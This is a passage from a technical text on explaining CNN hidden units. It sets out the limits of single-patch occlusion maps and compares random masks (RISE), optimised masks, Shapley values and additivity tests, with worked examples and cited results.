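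The correlations are also limited because they treat the occlusion map as the correct answer. When a finding is much larger than the patch, covering part of it may hardly affect the score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends testing several mask sizes on tissue images, and removing or restoring the highest-ranked regions to see how the prediction changes. Repeating Qiu's comparison with other patch sizes would show whether PACE still agrees least.

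## What covering one patch at a time cannot show

When an occluder hides part of a large finding on an X-ray, the classifier's score may stay the same because the rest of the finding is still visible. Maps of hidden units have the same problem. Each value in a discrepancy map measures how much a unit's activation changes when one patch is covered and the rest of the image is left visible, so the map can't show how patches affect the unit in combination.

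### Two cues and three units

Suppose a unit's receptive field contains two cues, such as a dog's left and right eyes, with strengths *a* and *b*. Covering a cue sets its strength to 0. The table compares three units, each with an activation of 10.

| Unit | *a* | *b* | Change from covering *a* | Change from covering *b* | Sum of the two changes | Change from covering both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
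| max(*a*, *b*) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| *a* + *b* | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| min(*a*, *b*) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The single-patch map of the max unit is blank, although the unit depends entirely on the two eyes. For the min unit, covering either eye removes the whole response, so the changes add up to twice the activation.

Both cases arise easily in real networks. Max pooling computes a maximum, and a unit with the activation ReLU(*a* + *b* − 10) behaves like the min unit when both cues have strength 10, since removing either cue brings the output to zero. Using gradients instead of occlusion doesn't solve the problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs and levels off once the sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, setting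 either to 0 doesn't change the output, and the gradient is also zero.

A larger occluder that hides both eyes lowers all three activations by 10. Comparing this with the small occluder's effect separates the units: the change jumps from 0 to 10 for the max unit, doubles for the sum and stays the same for the min unit. In a photograph, however, an occluder that covers both eyes also covers whatever lies between them. Two small occluders avoid this, and they give a measure of interaction:

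*I*(*a*, *b*) = change from covering both − change from covering *a* − change from covering *b*

This is +10 for the max unit, 0 for the sum unit and −10 for the min unit. A positive value means the patches can replace each other, and a negative value means the unit needs both.

Testing every pair on the 2014 grid of 5,329 positions would take 14.2 million passes per photograph, or about four hours at 1,000 images a second. Dividing a pool5 field into a coarser grid of 7 × 7 patches, each 28 pixels wide, reduces this to 1,176 pairs. If one pair has an unusually large effect, the experimenter can leave one occluder in place and sweep the other over the fine grid. Testing pairs would still miss three equally strong cues that can each drive the unit alone, because covering any two of them doesn't change the unit's response.

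### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many patches at once, chosen at random. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Draw a grid of 7 × 7 cells and set each to 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, then crop it at a random offset.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, which darkens the areas under the zeros.
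4. Run the masked image through the network and record the output.
5. Repeat with thousands of masks and average them, weighting each by its output.

The method corrects for how often the masks keep each pixel, so a pixel's value is the average output over the masks that keep it. Petsiuk and colleagues apply it to classifiers, but the output could also be a unit's activation at a fixed position.

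For the max unit, every mask that keeps the left eye gives an activation of 10, so the eye's value is 10. A patch with no influence gets 7.5, the average over all masks, because three masks in four keep at least one eye. For the sum unit, an eye gets 7.5 and a patch with no influence gets 5. For the min unit, the values are 5 and 2.5. The max unit's map now shows the eyes, but in all three maps the eyes exceed the background by exactly 2.5. The maps therefore differ only in their background level, and rescaling them for display removes that difference.

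Petsiuk and colleagues report that their method scores better than a sliding occluder on ImageNet. For the deletion score, they remove pixels from most to least important and take the area under the curve of the class probability, so lower is better. For the insertion score, they add pixels to a blurred image in the same order, so higher is better.

| Network | Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
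| ResNet50 | Sliding occluder | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| ResNet50 | RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| VGG16 | Sliding occluder | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.098 | 0.666 |

The comparison between RISE and the sliding occluder isn't quite even. The occluder was 64 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time, which takes 441 passes on an image 224 pixels wide. RISE used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, with cells half as wide as the occluder. Computing either score also involves changing many pixels together, which is closer to random masking than to covering a single patch.

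The maps sometimes contain background noise, which Petsiuk and colleagues attribute partly to the limited number of masks. This could be worse for hidden units. If a unit needs five separate cues, only about one mask in 32 keeps them all, so 4,000 masks would activate it about 125 times. RISE is still useful as a control because it needs no access to the network's internals. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares it with methods that rely on gradients or internal activations. By this test, a method that can't beat RISE has gained no benefit from that access.

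### Optimised masks

Another approach is to search for the best mask. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the share of the image that stays visible, for example 5%, and blur the rest. They adjust the mask by gradient steps to make the output as high as possible, then repeat the search with larger shares to find the smallest area that keeps the output at its original level. They allow only smooth masks, because an unrestricted search tends to find odd patterns that exploit quirks of the network.

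The search takes 1,600 steps for each of the six shares, or 9,600 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 5,329 forward passes for the 2014 sweep.

Fong and colleagues also describe the reverse search, for a region whose removal lowers the output most. Running both searches separates the three units:

| Unit | Smallest region that keeps the activation at 10 | Smallest region whose removal brings it to 0 |
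|---|---|---|
| max(*a*, *b*) | Either eye | Both eyes |
| *a* + *b* | Both eyes | Both eyes |
| min(*a*, *b*) | Both eyes | Either eye |

Running only one search can be misleading. For the max unit, the region that preserves the activation contains only one eye, chosen arbitrarily, so the other eye seems irrelevant.

Most of the reported numbers are for classifiers. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on the labelled object. On a standard set of photographs with VGG16, optimised masks scored 88.0%, RISE scored 86.9% and always choosing the centre of the image scored 69.6%. With ResNet50, optimised masks scored 88.9%, slightly below two gradient-based methods. The differences between the methods are small, and the test measures how often a map locates the object, not whether the network uses that region.

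Fong and colleagues also found that, in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, enlarging the visible area up to the smallest sufficient one never lowered the score. They take this as a sign that the network mostly accumulates evidence steadily. The max and min units would pass the same test, because showing another eye never lowers their activation, so passing it doesn't mean that the evidence is additive.

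### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the result of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are patches. Starting from a fully covered field, an experimenter uncovers the patches one by one and notes how much each raises the activation. A patch's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. With *v*(*S*) for the activation when only the patches in the set *S* are visible, the definition in *Verified SHAP* (2026) becomes:

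φ(*i*) = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × (*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*))

Two eyes can be added in two orders. In the max unit, an eye contributes 10 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. In the min unit, it contributes 0 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second. Its average contribution is 5 in both units, and also in the sum unit. These averages add up to the activation, which corrects both errors of the single-patch map, but the three units get identical maps even though they combine their cues differently. Telling them apart still requires covering pairs of patches.

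Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the activation for every possible set of visible patches. A 4 × 4 grid needs 65,536 passes, which take about a minute at 1,000 images a second. A 7 × 7 grid needs 563 trillion, which would take almost 18,000 years. In practice, people estimate the values by sampling random orders of the patches. With 100 orders, a 7 × 7 grid takes about 4,800 passes per photograph, roughly as many as the ordinary sweep, although each patch is far larger than an 11-pixel occluder. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that Shapley values, unlike one-region occlusion, account for how a region's importance depends on which others are present. It also cites earlier criticism that their meaning becomes doubtful when features depend on each other, as neighbouring patches of a photograph usually do.

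Some studies use these tools to find how hidden units affect the output, rather than which patches drive a unit. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) treats the units as players and measures the network's performance with different sets of them. For a network that generates faces, each unit's contribution is itself an image. Fong and colleagues optimise masks over the channels of one GoogLeNet layer, and in one example 25 of the 528 channels were enough to keep the class score. The same calculations would work with patches as players and one unit's activation as the result.

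### Testing whether the changes add up

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give a test that can reveal interactions a map misses, without searching for them. A method satisfies *sensitivity-n* if, for every set of *n* features, its values for those features add up to the change in output from removing them all together. Occluding one feature at a time satisfies this for *n* = 1 by definition. For the max unit it fails at *n* = 2, because the values add up to 0 but removing both features changes the output by 10. Shapley values are correct for the max unit at *n* = 2 but not at *n* = 1, because each feature's value is 5 but removing either one alone doesn't change the output.

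Ancona and colleagues prove that occlusion and the four gradient-based methods they study can satisfy the condition for every *n* only if the network behaves linearly. These methods give each feature a single number, which is not enough to describe interactions between features.

Ancona and colleagues therefore measure how closely the predicted and real changes correlate, using 100 random sets of features of each size and averaging over 1,000 inputs per dataset. In every experiment, the correlation for single-feature occlusion fell steadily as the sets grew, though in simple networks it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets. In one example, an image of a handwritten zero, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output fastest at first. After about 20 pixels, a better ranking came from integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient while the image fades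 in from a blank. The researchers suggest that single pixels in the middle of the zero matter little alone but a good deal together.

The test carries over easily to a unit. For one photograph, an experimenter can pick random sets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 patches that don't overlap, cover each set at once, and plot the real change against the sum of the separate changes from the discrepancy map. With 100 sets of each size, this takes 500 passes, compared with 5,329 for the map. Points above the diagonal indicate patches that can replace each other, and points below it indicate patches that the unit needs together. The plot is more informative than the correlation, which would be perfect even if every real change were half the sum. If the points stay close to the diagonal, the single-patch map is probably a fair description of the unit's response to that photograph.

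### What the top images leave out

All of these methods also depend on the choice of photographs. With *K* = 25 and a set of 200,000 photographs, the averaged map is computed from one image in 8,000, and it describes the unit only when it responds most strongly.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined how well a unit's strongest responses represent the rest. They recorded AlexNet's units for 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Units looked misleadingly selective when judged by the 60 images that activated them most, the measure Zhou and colleagues used to identify "object detectors". Over the full range of images, even the most selective units missed many members of their best class, responded to many images from other classes, or both. A unit that responds to dogs' faces in general would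 do badly on this test, because its responses to other breeds would count as false alarms whichever breed it was tested on. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that a map made from a unit's top images also holds for ordinary ones.

An experimenter can check whether a map made from the images that activate a unit most strongly also applies to weaker responses by making a second map from images with about half the maximum activation. Each change should first be divided by the activation for the uncovered image, because the activation can't fall by more than its original value. If the second map has the same width and centre, the first also describes these weaker responses. If it is clearly different, the unit may respond to another pattern at that level, or the images may contain only part of the usual one. Images with only part of the pattern can reveal a dependence that the full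 pattern hides. For example, if a unit responds to either eye of a dog, covering one eye may have little effect while the other is visible, so the dependence is easier to detect in a profile photograph.

Averaging causes a different problem when a unit responds strongly to more than one kind of object or pattern. Suppose that 15 of the top 25 images show small lamps and give Gaussian maps with σ = 10 pixels, while the other 10 show printed text and give maps with the same peak height but σ = 30 pixels. The widths at half the peak are 24 and 71 pixels, but the average map has a width of 33 pixels, which describes neither group. Comparing the average maps of odd-ranked and even-ranked images won't reveal this, because both halves are likely to contain lamps and text. It is better to correlate the recentred maps with one another, sort them into groups and average each group separately, though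 25 images may be too few to split this way.

The measured width may also follow the size of objects in the image set. If dogs' heads are usually about 70 pixels wide in the photographs, a unit that responds to heads will tend to have a map of about that width, even if it could use a larger region. Rescaling the top images around the centre of the chosen field would test this. If the measured field is 70 pixels wide and the images are enlarged by a factor of 1.4, there are three likely outcomes:

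| Activation after enlarging | New width | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Still high | About 98 pixels | The objects determined the first width |
| Still high | About 70 pixels | The unit uses only a region of this size |
| Much lower | Unreliable | The unit responds to objects of a particular size |

The last outcome is plausible for some units, because Places-CNN has several pool5 units for people at different scales. Testing such a unit requires a new search for top images in a rescaled copy of the whole set. If the new top images show different objects at the old size in pixels, the width is a property of the unit rather than of the photographs. The test could also help explain why the two 2014 networks have nearly the same average field sizes, since Zhou and colleagues describe using the same kind of mixed image set for both.

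### Can people predict the effect of an occluder?

Researchers often infer what a unit responds to from the images that activate it most. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether such images let people predict how an occluder will affect the unit's activation. They used 18 units from nine layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and defined a unit's activation as the average over its whole feature map, not the value at one position.

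For each trial, they took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and made two copies. They covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels in each copy with the average colour of that area. In one copy the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other it was where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly, and would be right half the time by guessing.

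Five groups of 50 online workers saw different aids, and each person completed 18 main trials. Four groups saw nine reference images for the unit:

- photographs that strongly activate it;
- synthetic images, which an algorithm had optimised to activate it;
- a mixture of photographs and synthetic images;
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch.

The fifth group saw no references and was right in 60% of trials, compared with 67% for synthetic images and 66% to 67% for the other aids. The difference between references and no references was statistically significant, but the differences between the aids were not. If people either knew the answer or guessed, they would have known it in about a third of trials at 67% accuracy and a fifth at 60%.

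Simple rules did almost as well. Choosing the copy whose square covered less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied area. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the same test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers.

The result for blurred photographs is the most relevant to occlusion maps. These references showed people which patch best preserved the unit's activation in nine other photographs, much as the segments of Zhou and colleagues show where a unit is active. People still did no better than with ordinary photographs, so people who know where a unit responds can't reliably tell what in that place it responds to. In the 2014 study, workers named a theme that most of a unit's images shared, which is easier than predicting how the unit reacts when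 part of an image is covered.

Accuracy varied widely between units, from below chance for one in an early layer to very high for a few others. It also tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies. Some trials may have been hard because other parts of the photograph could replace what the square hid, so both copies activated the unit about equally. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't test this, but they note that a square of fixed size can't precisely cover the part that drives a unit. Repeating the task with pairs of smaller occluders would show whether people can tell when a unit needs two cues together and when either is enough.
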